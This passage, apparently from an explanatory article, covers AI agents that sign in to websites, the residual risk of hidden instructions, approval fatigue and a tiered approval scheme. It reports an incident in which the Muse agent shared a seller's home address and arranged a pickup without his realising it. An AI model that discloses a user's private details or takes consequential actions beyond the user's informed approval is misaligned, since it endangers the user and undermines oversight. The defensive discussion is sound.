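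Since 2 December, dots have also been able to sign in to websites with a user's saved logins. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that once the user approves a sign-in, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. With the password manager 1Password, the model never receives the password. This protects the password from theft, but a dot that is signed in to a shop may still be able to do much of what the password allows. OpenAI acknowledges that its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk but do not remove it.

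### Permitted actions, wrong advice and careless approval

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. In September 2026 a man used Muse to sell something on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price with a buyer, shared the man's home address and arranged a pickup, but he did not realise that someone was coming. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Meta was investigating, and that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used ones he had already given. Sellers normally give buyers an address for pickup, so a rule against sharing addresses would also have blocked many legitimate sales.

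Limits on actions also do not prevent bad advice. If the solicitor's assistant tells her that a court deadline is on Friday when it is on Thursday, the assistant has used only its permission to read. For failures like this, developers still depend on training and safety classifiers.

Many designs ask the user to approve each difficult case. This works only if the user reads the request. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that people annoyed by the requests stop reading them.

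Reducing the number of routine approval requests makes harmful ones a larger share of what the user sees. If an agent requests approval 40 times a day and makes one harmful request every 100 days, the user sees 3,999 harmless requests for each harmful one. If software settles the routine cases and the agent requests approval only four times a day, the user sees 399 harmless requests for each harmful one. Tallam and Miller propose letting an agent read public or openly shared information without approval, requiring a quick confirmation for some changes within the user's own account, and requiring stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders.

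Even a careful user can approve the wrong thing if the approval request is unclear. Few people can judge a line of computer code, and an email may contain characters that don't show on the screen. A request works better if it describes the effect in plain words. The Marketplace seller would have known that someone was coming if he had read a request such as "Give this buyer your home address for a pickup at six?"
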